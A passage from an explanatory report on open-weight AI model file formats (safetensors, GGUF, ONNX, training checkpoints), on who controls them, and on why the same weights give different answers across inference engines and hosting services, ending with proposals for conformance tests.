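A fixed page is hard to edit. If the customer's lawyer replaces "each invoice" with "every undisputed invoice", Word wraps the extra text onto the next line. In the PDF, the first line runs past the edge of the column because nothing in the commands above marks the two lines as one paragraph. An editing program has to guess whether they belong together.

*Electronic Document Interchange and Distribution Based on the Portable Document Format* acknowledges that a final-form file need not record which text a program generated automatically, such as a page number, or which elements belong together. The paper expresses the hope of adding that information later. Since 2001, PDFs have been able to include tags that mark headings and paragraphs, which help screen readers and make text easier to extract. The tags are optional, though, and they do not restore a spreadsheet's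 formulas or a contract's tracked changes.

An office that keeps its old contracts in PDF can therefore change word processors and still read them all, so it has fewer files to convert. Its templates, drafts and working spreadsheets have to stay in .docx, .xlsx or ODF and still have the problems of those formats. The UK government's 2014 rule also distinguished between documents for reading and documents for editing. An AI model's weights are more like the finished contracts, because many customers run them exactly as the developer supplied them.

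## What is in an AI model's files, and who controls the formats?

A customer who downloads an open-weight model gets a folder of files. Most developers put theirs on the Hugging Face Hub, a website whose owner, Hugging Face, also writes much of the software that people use to run models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counts more than 3 million models there. For a text model, the folder usually looks something like this:

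| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| model.safetensors (often in several parts) | The weights |
| config.json | The name of the model's architecture and its dimensions, such as the number of layers |
| tokenizer.json | The vocabulary, and the rules for splitting text into pieces |
| chat_template.jinja | The rule that turns a conversation into the text the model expects |
| LICENSE | What users may do with the model |

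The weights take up almost all of the space, but an engine needs more than the weights to run a model. A model works on numbers, so the tokeniser first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. SmolLM-135M, a small model from Hugging Face, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the first matrix in its weights file has a row of 576 numbers for each one. With another model's tokeniser, the engine would look up the wrong rows and produce nonsense.

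Developers also train a chat model on conversations in a particular layout, with markers that show where each turn begins. The chat template produces that layout. It is a short program in a templating language called Jinja, so even this part of the download is code.

The folder usually lacks the code that defines the computation. The configuration file only names an architecture, such as Llama, and the inference engine must already have code for it. An engine without that code can't run the model, even if it can read the files. Developers of a new architecture sometimes add their own Python code to the folder, and users must decide whether to trust it.

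### Files that can run code

In the early years, each machine-learning framework saved models in its own format. PyTorch used .pt or .pth files, TensorFlow used .pb and Caffe used .caffemodel. *Choosing the right format for your AI model* says this left developers with "isolated 'islands' of models". PyTorch, which most researchers came to use, relied on pickle, Python's general method for saving objects.

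A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. One of these instructions calls a function, and the file supplies the function's name and inputs. Normally the function builds a matrix. An attacker can instead name the function that runs system commands, so anyone who opens the file runs the attacker's command, which could copy their passwords.

Researchers could tolerate this risk while they mostly exchanged models with people they knew. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the risk became unacceptable once strangers were downloading each other's models. The company designed safetensors as a format that can hold data but no instructions. Microsoft had made a similar change to Office in 2007, when it barred macros from .docx files and gave documents with macros a separate extension, .docm.

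The new format was therefore created mainly for safety, and had little to do with freeing customers from a supplier. PyTorch has since made pickle less dangerous too. As of version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loader by default refuses functions that are not on an approved list.

Safetensors makes only the weights file safe. Python code in the same folder can still do anything the user's account can do, and the chat template can also be a security risk. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, a package for running models from Python, fixed a flaw that let a malicious chat template run commands on the user's computer.

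### Safetensors, byte by byte

According to Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, a safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header comes next and describes each matrix in the file in JSON, a common text notation for lists of names and values. The numbers come last, with no gaps.

Take a file with one small matrix, called w:

```
1  2
3  4
```

If each number takes 32 bits, or four bytes, the matrix takes up 16 bytes. The header for it is:

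```json
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

Here F32 stands for 32-bit numbers, the shape is two rows by two columns, and the offsets show that the matrix starts at byte 0 of the data and ends just before byte 16. The header is 57 characters long. A program may add spaces at the end, and seven of them bring it to 64, a multiple of eight, which makes the data quicker to load. The whole file is then 88 bytes:

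| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | Header length: 64, which is 40 in base 16 |
| 8–71 | The text above and seven spaces | Header |
| 72–75 | 00 00 80 3F | 1 |
| 76–79 | 00 00 00 40 | 2 |
| 80–83 | 00 00 40 40 | 3 |
| 84–87 | 00 00 80 40 | 4 |

The numbers fill the first row and then the second, according to a copy of the project's notes on GitLink. A program that filled the columns first would swap the 2 and the 3.

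Real files follow the same pattern. SmolLM-135M's header is 30,368 bytes long, and its first entry describes the vocabulary matrix, which occupies 49,152 × 576 × 4 = 113,246,208 bytes. Because the header gives the position of every matrix, an engine can fetch one without reading the rest. This helps when a model is too big for a single chip and each chip needs only some of the matrices. The header may be up to 100 MB. Developers can add notes to it, but Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* calls these notes "purely informative".

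A programmer could write a basic reader for this format in an afternoon, mostly because a safetensors file records so little.

### What the numbers leave out

The 88-byte file does not record what an engine should do with the matrix. Suppose a tiny model takes in the numbers 5 and −3 and has two steps. It multiplies the input by the matrix, and it replaces any negative numbers with zero.

If the multiplication comes first, it gives 1 × 5 + 2 × (−3) = −1 and 3 × 5 + 4 × (−3) = 3. Replacing the negative number with 0 then leaves 0 and 3. If the replacement comes first, the input becomes 5 and 0, and the multiplication gives 5 and 15. These are two different models, but their safetensors files would be identical.

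A large model has hundreds of matrices and many more choices about how to use them. The matrix names give a programmer hints, and the configuration file identifies the architecture, but the exact order of operations is in the engine's code. This is a much larger gap than the missing line breaks in a Word file, because a model can't do anything without its operations.

### GGUF puts everything in one file

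GGUF came out of an effort to run large models on ordinary computers. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, an inference engine whose main goal was to run Meta's LLaMA model on a MacBook. Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that Meta's own release required PyTorch and Nvidia hardware.

The engine's earlier file formats did not record which architecture a model used, and developers could not add a new setting without breaking existing files. GGUF fixed this by storing each setting with a name. According to Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the specification, one file should contain everything needed to load the model. A GGUF file begins with the letters GGUF, the format's version, and a count of the matrices and settings. The settings follow, and might include:

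```
general.architecture = "llama"
general.license = "apache-2.0"
llama.block_count = 32
tokenizer.ggml.tokens = (the vocabulary)
tokenizer.chat_template = (the template)
```

A list of the matrices comes next, followed by the numbers. An office worker can copy one file to a laptop and start using it, which is easier than keeping a folder together.

GGUF also handles quantised weights, which use fewer bits to save memory, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. In a type called Q4_0, each weight takes four bits, and every 32 weights share a 16-bit scale. To recover a weight, the engine subtracts 8 from the stored number, which lies between 0 and 15, and multiplies the result by the scale. If the scale is 0.02 and the stored number is 11, the weight is 0.06. The 32 weights and their scale take up 18 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 7 billion weights then needs about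 3.9 GB instead of the 14 GB it needs at 16 bits per weight, which often determines whether a laptop can run it.

The GGUF specification lists 32 number types by name, including Q4_0, but does not explain how to unpack them. Developers of other engines must learn this from the source code of GGML, the library llama.cpp is built on. That code is public and anyone may reuse it, so the task is easier than working out what Microsoft Office does beyond its specification.

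Other parts of the specification are also loose. It warns that the built-in tokeniser may be less accurate than the model's original one. Developers may rearrange a model's matrices when they convert it, and the setting that records this is optional. The specification describes storing the order of operations as "a future extension", so when a GGUF file gives a model's architecture as "llama", the engine must still supply that order.

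### ONNX records the operations

Facebook and Microsoft created the Open Neural Network Exchange format, ONNX, in 2017 so that developers could build a model in one framework and run it in another. An ONNX file contains the weights together with a graph, a list of operations that shows which result feeds into which. For the version of the tiny model that replaces negative numbers first, the graph is roughly:

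```
r = Relu(x)
y = MatMul(w, r)
```

Relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and MatMul multiplies matrices. To run this model, an engine needs only code for each operator, not code written for the model itself. ONNX has roughly 200 operators.

The operators have versions because their definitions sometimes change. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For inputs with more than two dimensions, older versions by default made everything after the first dimension add up to 1, whereas version 13 does this only along the last dimension. The same graph could give different answers under the two rules, so each file records the version it uses to let an engine apply the right one.

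The table compares the three formats.

| | Safetensors | GGUF | ONNX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes, usually quantised | Yes |
| Tokeniser and chat template | In separate files | In the same file | Usually in separate files |
| Order of operations | No | No, only the architecture's name | Yes |
| Code the engine needs | For each architecture | For each architecture and number type | For each operator |

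Safetensors is the default format on the Hub and GGUF is the usual choice for laptops, although ONNX files depend least on code built into the engine and so seem to offer the best protection against lock-in. Developers of engines for large language models generally prefer to write fast code for a whole architecture, and popular text models are similar enough to make this worthwhile. An engine built this way has little use for the graph in an ONNX file. ONNX also uses an encoding that limits a single file to 2 GB, so large models have to keep their weights in separate files.

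Suppliers can also extend ONNX by defining operators under their own name. Microsoft's engine, ONNX Runtime, has a set whose names begin with "com.microsoft", including one for multiplying 4-bit weights. A model that uses these operators is a valid ONNX file, but other engines may not be able to run it. Microsoft's additions to .docx cause a similar problem for other word processors.

PDF owed much of its success to its narrow task, and the same may be true of safetensors. Safetensors became easy to exchange because it covers so little, while inference engines still handle the hard part of running a model.

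### Training checkpoints

A customer who only runs a model needs the final weights, but a developer who wants to pause training and resume it later has to save much more. The optimiser, the part of the training software that adjusts every weight slightly at each step, bases its adjustments partly on earlier steps. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the recent adjustments indicated by the data and one of their squares.

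Developers also often keep two copies of the weights. The computation uses 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, but many small adjustments would vanish in rounding, so the optimiser adds them to a 32-bit copy. For a model with 7 billion weights, a common setup gives these sizes:

| Saved for each weight | Bytes | Total for 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit copy | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit copy | 4 | 28 GB |
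| Average of recent adjustments | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 28 GB |
| Full training state | 14 | 98 GB |

The full state is seven times as large as the weights a customer would download. A team can leave out the 16-bit copy, which can be recreated by rounding the 32-bit one, and store only 84 GB. The checkpoint also needs a few small items, such as the number of steps completed, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator. Training can continue without the averages, but it may go badly until the optimiser has rebuilt them.

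Large models train on many machines at once, and each machine holds only part of the state. To save time, each machine writes its own part, or shard, so a checkpoint may consist of hundreds of files whose layout matches the cluster that wrote them. A company that moves its training to another cloud supplier will often get a different number of machines and have to divide the state differently.

Suppose four machines each hold 250 rows of a 1,000-row matrix, and the new cluster has five machines that will each hold 200. The second new machine needs rows 201 to 400, so it reads rows 201 to 250 from the first old file and rows 251 to 400 from the second. The software has to do the same for the 32-bit copy and both averages, or the optimiser will apply one weight's history to another.

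There are two usual ways to load a sharded checkpoint onto a different set of machines. One is to merge all the shards into a complete checkpoint and split it again, which is simple but needs a lot of storage and time. The other is to save an index that records where each shard belongs in the full matrix, so that each new machine can read just the rows it needs. PyTorch's distributed checkpoint tool uses the second method.

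Merging can also go wrong without an error message. Some training programs combine three matrices from the same layer into one to speed up the calculation, and give every machine a slice of each. Joining the shards end to end then produces a matrix of the right size with its rows in the wrong order. Correct conversion therefore depends on how the original program arranged the matrix, which a format that stores only numbers and shapes does not record.

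A standard for training checkpoints would mostly help the companies that train large models, by making it easier to change cloud suppliers or training software. It would make little difference to most other customers, because most developers publish only the weights. A business can fine-tune a model (train it a little further on its own examples) with the weights alone, because it can start the optimiser afresh.

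### Who controls safetensors?

Hugging Face owned safetensors until 8 April 2026, when it gave the project to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and code repository and governs the project. Matt White, the PyTorch Foundation's chief technology officer, calls safetensors "a de facto standard for open-weight model distribution" in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

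Everyday control of safetensors has changed less since April. Hugging Face's two core maintainers sit on the technical steering committee and, in Hugging Face's words, "continue to lead the project day-to-day". Anyone may now become a maintainer through a written procedure, so other companies could gain more influence over time. Adobe gave up more control of PDF than Hugging Face has of safetensors, because ISO's committee drew experts from many companies.

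This may not matter much for existing models because the format is so simple. Hugging Face promises that current files will keep working, and an unwelcome change to the format could not make old files unreadable.

Future additions matter more, because chip makers design their hardware around particular number types, and a company whose type the project adopted late would be at a disadvantage. The developers plan to formalise support for 8-bit numbers, for two popular quantisation methods called GPTQ and AWQ, and for whole numbers smaller than a byte. They also plan to support loading weights directly onto accelerators through CUDA and ROCm, the software for Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which suggests that the project does not currently favour either company.

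Hugging Face is also working with the PyTorch team to let PyTorch itself save models as safetensors, which could remove the need for pickle in much everyday work. The developers also want to make it easier for each machine to load only the part of a model it needs, although this does not by itself solve the problem of converting a full training checkpoint.

### GGUF moves to Hugging Face

Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face on 20 February 2026, so the developers who maintain GGUF now work for the company whose employees lead safetensors. GGUF did not go to a foundation when ggml.ai joined, although safetensors has gone to one.

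According to the GGUF specification, its developers wanted their own format partly because other formats had little support for 4-bit weights and would have made llama.cpp depend on more outside software. The specification also lists "lack of control over direction of future development" as a drawback of those formats. Outsiders can add settings to GGUF files under their own names, and a widely used one "may be promoted to a standardized key". The specification does not set out who decides this or how anyone could appeal.

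GGUF is an open standard by Shah and Kesan's definition, but it would not have met Massachusetts's stricter test, because no standards body has affirmed it.

GGUF also depends heavily on one implementation. According to *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026), the local AI programs Ollama, LM Studio and Jan all use llama.cpp's engine. Users can switch between them easily, but if the engine misreads a model, all three programs probably will too. ODF similarly depended on OpenOffice.org and related programs.

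On 22 September 2026, Hugging Face announced that Transformers, its library for running models, could run GGUF files efficiently. This gives users another way to run the same file, though it comes from the same company.

The llama.cpp team released version 1.0.0 in November, and *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (Bevenius, 2026) presents it as a stronger foundation for local AI. *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that with this release the team promised to mark incompatible changes more clearly, because more and more developers build applications on its software. Those developers will not get a vote on the changes.

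Transformers may give Hugging Face more influence than either file format. The February announcement, which Willison quotes, calls the library the "source of truth" for AI model definitions. Other engines often copy the Transformers version of a new architecture, so the library supplies much of what safetensors and GGUF leave out. Anyone may modify the open-source code, but Hugging Face decides what goes into the official version. Willison is optimistic about llama.cpp because he thinks the company has been a good steward of Transformers.

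### Nvidia's offer for Hugging Face

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. As of 4 December, both companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

If they do, Nvidia will employ the people who lead both safetensors and GGUF, and will own Transformers and the Hub. That would be an odd outcome for llama.cpp, which first became popular partly because it let people run LLaMA without Nvidia's hardware. Gerganov welcomes Nvidia's support and expects it to help the project reach its long-term goals.

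Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and keep supporting other companies' chips, and that users will not need Nvidia's hardware to build or run anything through the site. But the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

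Nvidia could not easily close the formats. The Linux Foundation owns the safetensors trademark, and if Nvidia made GGUF worse, other developers could copy the code and continue without Nvidia. But Nvidia could favour its own chips while keeping the formats open. It has its own 4-bit number type, NVFP4. If Transformers and llama.cpp supported each new Nvidia type on the day of its release, and AMD's types six months later, customers would have a reason to buy Nvidia's chips even though every file still followed an open specification. There is no evidence that Nvidia plans this, but Microsoft shaped what people use without breaking a standard when it made Transitional the default in Word.

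ONNX is not part of the deal. Its founders handed it to the Linux Foundation's AI group in 2019, and an elected steering committee now runs it. Microsoft still has a lot of influence because it maintains ONNX Runtime, where it can add operators without waiting for the committee.

### The formal standards that already exist

ISO, IEC and IEEE have not approved any of these formats, although all three have published standards for AI models. IEEE 2941, published in 2021, covers how to represent, compress, distribute and manage models. ISO/IEC 15938-17, published in 2022 and developed by MPEG, the group known for its video standards, mainly specifies how to compress neural networks for storage and transmission.

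Industry consortia have written other formats. Khronos, which maintains the Vulkan graphics standard, released its Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF) in 2018. Like ONNX, it stores the order of operations with the weights. The Predictive Model Markup Language (PMML) dates from the late 1990s. It uses XML to describe statistical models, such as one a bank might use to score loan applications, and it can also describe simple neural networks.

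People who work with large language models seem to have made little use of the formal standards. *GGUF, the long way around* (Boykis, 2024) lists four ways people used such models at the time: through a supplier's servers, as downloads from Hugging Face, as GGUF files, and as ONNX files. The list includes none of the formal standards. However, it is only one engineer's account and would miss a compression standard used inside a camera or a phone, so it does not show that nobody uses them.

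Timing probably explains some of this. NNEF came out a year after ONNX, which already had the backing of Microsoft and of Facebook, whose researchers had created PyTorch. PMML's designers wanted to describe particular kinds of statistical model, and would have needed to extend it considerably to cover models that appeared twenty years later. The people who designed safetensors and GGUF also had an immediate problem to solve, and could add their formats to popular software without waiting for a vote.

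The files nevertheless use many formal standards. The 32-bit numbers in a safetensors file follow IEEE 754, which IEEE first published in 1985. The file's header uses JSON, which Ecma standardised in 2013. GGUF files identify a model's languages by ISO codes and its licence by names from SPDX, which is also an ISO standard. One of GGUF's newer number types, MXFP4, comes from a specification that AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm published in 2023.

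Developers have adopted common standards for small parts of a model file, most of which change slowly, but whole models change much faster. The GGUF specification has retired eight of the number types it once listed. If a committee had approved those types, it would have had to revise its standard each time one was retired or leave the standard out of date.

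## Does the same model file behave the same in different software?

The same model file may give different answers in different software. The weights are the same numbers wherever they run, but the inference engine supplies everything the file leaves out, and two engines may supply it differently. A company that moves an open-weight model to a cheaper host may therefore get worse answers without seeing an error message.

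### How identical weights give different answers

Some differences arise before the engine does any arithmetic. If the engine lays out a conversation differently from those used in training, the model's answers are likely to get worse. Tool calls are especially easy to get wrong. In a tool call, the model has to write a request in a fixed format for another program to do something, such as look up an order.

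The error may be in the model's own folder. vLLM is an open-source engine that many hosts use. Its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to fix tool calls in Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It recommends using copies of the model with updated chat templates, so changing the engine was not enough. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a Hugging Face user reported that the template OpenAI shipped with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b differed from OpenAI's description of the format, mostly around tool calls.

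A host may also quantise the weights to fit the model on cheaper hardware. Quantising introduces small rounding errors across the billions of weights in a large model.

New architectures can require operations that an engine doesn't support. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, vLLM's developers had to write new code for the model's way of relating words to each other and for reusing earlier results (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). Customers can notice this fault because the model usually won't run.

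Rounding is harder to notice. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a model has written "Payment is due within 30" and the next word will be either "days" or "calendar", whichever scores higher. The score for "calendar" is 10.5. The score for "days" is the sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −90, which is exactly 10.8. A chip that keeps only three significant digits could get either of these results:

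| Order of addition | Running total for "days" | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 90 | 100, 100, 10 | calendar |
| 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 − 90 | 0.8, 101, 11 | days |

In the first row, each 0.4 disappears when the chip adds it to 100. In the second row, the chip adds the two 0.4s first, and their sum of 0.8 is enough to round the total up to 101. Real engines usually keep more digits while adding, so only words with almost equal scores swap ranks. But each word affects the ones after it, so one different word can change the rest of a long answer.

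Different engines add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic on a chip. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same multiplication, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. But even a single engine can vary, because hosts process customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers.

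Thinking Machines sent a model the same request 1,000 times, with the engine set to always choose the highest-scoring token. The model gave 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens, as msuiche recounts in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*.

Engineers can prevent this by making the kernels add in the same order whatever the batch size, but doing so slows the engine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of such a mode in SGLang, another open-source engine. One prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, but every prompt produced only one in the new mode. This makes SGLang consistent with itself, but another engine with its own fixed order could still consistently produce a different output from SGLang's.

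### When a converter changes the model

ONNX files leave less to the engine, but most developers build their models in PyTorch or another framework, and a converter must replace each operation with an ONNX equivalent. For example, PyTorch's function for finding the largest number in each row becomes two ONNX operators, one that finds the number and one that finds its position.

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare et al., 2023) examined 200 resolved bug reports, half about PyTorch's ONNX converter and half about TensorFlow's. It traced 74% of the failures to the step that replaces individual operations with ONNX equivalents. The converter crashed in 56% of the cases. In 33% it produced a model that looked valid but computed the wrong thing, which is worse because a developer might ship it to customers.

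These are shares of reported bugs, so they don't show how often conversion goes wrong. To estimate that, the researchers converted real models from Hugging Face and thousands of randomly generated ones, then compared outputs before and after. The outputs changed in 20 conversions of real models, about 1%. Most of the 3,544 random models failed before the researchers could compare outputs. Of the 1,244 that ran, 320 (26%) gave different outputs, or 9% of all the random models.

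Some of those differences were probably harmless. The study followed PyTorch's checker and required outputs to differ by less than 10⁻⁷. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a model could fail the test because one output was rounded differently. The program that generated the random models normally allows a difference of 10⁻³, ten thousand times larger. Jajal and colleagues found no well-established tolerance.

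Unusual combinations of operators seem to matter more than changes to the ONNX standard. Of the 320 random models with different outputs, 312 contained a sequence of operators that appeared in none of the correctly converted models, and the converters' own tests covered few of these sequences. The standard's first 18 sets of operators brought 149 additions and 217 updates, but larger revisions were only weakly associated with more bug reports. Even if the standard defined every operator perfectly, developers could still have to test combinations of operators to find such bugs.

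### Did hosts serve the weights that Meta published?

A hosting company's customers can't inspect the model file it runs, but Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) describe a way to check it from outside in *Model Equality Testing*. They sent the same prompts to a host and to their own reference copy of the published model, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each. They then measured whether the host's answers were as similar to the reference copy's answers as those were to each other.

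To compare two answers, they counted the positions where both had the same character. The full measure is

*distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups*

Suppose the reference model answers "red" and "rod", and the host answers "tan" and "ten". The two answers in each group have the same letter at two positions. Of the four ways to pair a reference answer with a host answer, only "red" and "ten" match, at one position, so the average between the groups is 0.25. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5. If both sides ran the same model, the distance would be zero on average. The researchers repeatedly compared the reference model with itself to see how large a distance could arise by chance.

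In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. The prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages and, for the smaller models, also for code and ordinary chat answers. Eleven services gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. At the error rate the researchers chose, they would expect fewer than one such mismatch by chance.

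All four of Perplexity's services and three of Amazon's four failed. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Every service from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and says no host saw the results before publication.

The test doesn't show why the answers differ or whether they are worse. On coding problems, the distance between two services' answers was only moderately correlated with the difference in their accuracy. Still, only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter a model's answers, so most customers had no warning. An audit cost less than a dollar, which makes it practical for customers to run their own.

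### Comparisons of gpt-oss, 2025 and 2026

A company that hosts a model can change its answers by mistake. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on the problems from a US mathematics competition, 32 times at each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists median scores ranging from 93.3% at six hosts to 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's setting for reasoning effort. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure's score had risen to 93.3%.

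People who run models themselves can get different results too. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner reports gaps, sometimes of ten percentage points or more, between two set-ups in security tests of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The set-ups used different engines and different Nvidia chips, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two mattered.

Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an index that compares each host with a copy of the model that the company runs itself. The index covers tool calls, difficult science questions and questions about long documents. In August 2026, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-calling tasks, against 37% for the reference copy. Some hosts of GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, limited the length of answers so tightly that they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. The strictest scored half the reference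 copy's score or less on the science questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

By the autumn, hosts of gpt-oss-120b ranged from 72% of the reference score at Google to 101% at Amazon, according to Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language comparison page, *gpt-oss-120b (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*. A year earlier, Amazon had been near the bottom, and Cerebras, now at 87%, had shared first place. The two rounds used different tests, so the changes are only a rough guide, but customers can't rely on last year's ranking. Scores also varied within a single company, with DeepInfra offering two versions that scored 84% and 97%. The most expensive host charged almost nine times as much as the cheapest, so customers have good reason to shop around if they can tell which hosts run the model properly.

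### Moonshot tests its competitors

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent 4,000 requests to each host of Kimi K2 and compared the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. It checked whether calls were in the required format, with the right fields in the right places. In November 2025, hosts of the K2 0905 version scored between 72% and 100% on this check. Such errors add up over a long task. If they are independent, all the calls in a ten-call task will be in the right format about 60% of the time at 95% accuracy, but only about 4% of the time at 72%.

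Moonshot also scored whether each host called a tool on the same requests as its own service did. If the host and Moonshot's service each call a tool on 2,000 requests, and 1,500 of these are the same, the score is 75%. When Moonshot compared runs of its own service on a newer version, K2 Thinking, the scores averaged 76%, because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot therefore accepted any host that scored above 73%. Chutes scored 68% and did not qualify. It called tools on 3,657 requests, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot's service.

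The comparison is not quite neutral, since Moonshot sells the service that it uses as the standard. That service also renames the labels of earlier tool calls before a conversation reaches the model. Moonshot advises other hosts to do the same, and to restrict the model's output so that a call can't have the wrong format. A host that ran the published files without these extra steps could score badly. vLLM itself scored only 76% on format with K2 0905, and SGLang scored 73%.

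Moonshot released a broader set of tests with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. The new tests also cover images and very long answers, and take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the strange scores reported earlier to incorrect sampling settings, which control how randomly an engine picks each word. Moonshot's own service now enforces the correct settings in the model's reasoning mode. The company also gives hosts early access to new models and works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix errors in those engines, which should help every host that uses them.

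### Which faults could a file specification prevent?

A better specification would prevent some of these faults, mostly those that arise because the file is ambiguous.

| Fault | What a file specification could do |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous chat template | Define the exact text for every conversation, including tool calls |
| Undefined number type | Explain how to unpack each type |
| Wrong sampling settings | Store the recommended values, though a host may ignore them |
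| Converter bug | Define each operator, but leave testing to find the bug |
| Quantisation or short answer limits | Nothing, because the host chooses them |
| Different rounding | Fix the order of additions, at a high cost in speed |

Most of the largest gaps whose causes are known came from outside the file. Azure ran an outdated engine, CompactifAI sold compressed models, and some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers short. The causes of the gaps in tool calling are less clear, because a host may have used a bad template, misread the model's output, or both.

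A standard should not fix the order of additions. Chip makers gain speed by dividing the work in ways that suit their hardware, so requiring one order would slow some chips down, and the differences it would remove seldom matter.

A customer who downloads a model file can check that it is identical to the published one, but that check doesn't prove which model a host is running. Cryptographers have worked on methods that would let a host prove this, but Gao and colleagues cite one from 2022 that took 41 minutes to produce a proof for a single prediction by a small image model.

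### What a conformance test would check

Willison would like model developers to publish test cases that hosts or their customers could run, but points out that models do not give repeatable answers. Comparing probabilities instead of words would avoid much of this difficulty. A full test could have three stages:

1. The tester supplies conversations and checks that the engine turns each into exactly the right tokens. There is no rounding at this stage, so any difference is a fault.
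2. The engine reads a fixed text and gives its probabilities for the next token. The tester compares these with published values and allows a small tolerance.
3. The engine performs whole tasks, including tool calls, several times. The tester compares its average score with the reference model's.

The second stage might look like this for the payment clause, with invented figures and whole words for simplicity:

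| Next word | Reference | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|---|
| days | 52% | 48% | 30% |
| calendar | 45% | 49% | 66% |
| anything else | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Largest difference | | 4 points | 22 points |

With a tolerance of five points, Host A passes even though its most likely word has changed, and Host B fails. The tester then continues with the reference text, whichever word the host ranked first. Otherwise one early change would make all the later comparisons meaningless.

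The tolerance is the hardest part to choose. If it is too strict, honest hosts will fail because their chips round differently, and if it is too loose, a heavily quantised model will pass. A sensible approach would be to run the original weights on several engines and chips, measure how much the probabilities vary, and set the tolerance slightly above that variation.

Some hosts do not reveal probabilities, but Gao and colleagues' method needs only the text of the answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes another such method, by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the host and about 100 from a reference model that the tester runs, then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the host's answer among the others. If the host runs the same model, its answers should be spread evenly across the ranks over many prompts.

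Parts of such a test already exist. OpenAI publishes a compatibility test for gpt-oss that includes checks of tool calling. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* lets anyone run Moonshot's tool-call comparison from a third-party testing program. For the third stage, Artificial Analysis repeats each task 3 to 25 times and marks a host down only if the gap is larger than chance would explain.

The reference copy can have faults too, just as Word and OpenOffice.org could in Shah and Kesan's experiment. Artificial Analysis had to apply a fix to SGLang's handling of tool calls before it could use its copy of Muse Spark Open, Meta's open-weight model, as a reference, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. The same update corrected the answers to two of the test questions. Artificial Analysis publishes the engine versions and settings behind its reference copies, so hosts can check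 them and object.

Customers of a model host would need to keep repeating the test, because the host can change its engine or settings at any time after passing. An archive, by contrast, can check a PDF/A file once and rely on the result as long as the file stays the same.

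## What ties an AI customer to a supplier when the file format is open?

Suppose three online shops each use a language model to answer customers' emails and look up their orders. The first sends the emails to a closed model on its developer's servers. The second rents an open-weight model from a hosting company. The third has downloaded the same model and runs it on its own machines. The table shows what each shop would keep if its supplier closed the account.

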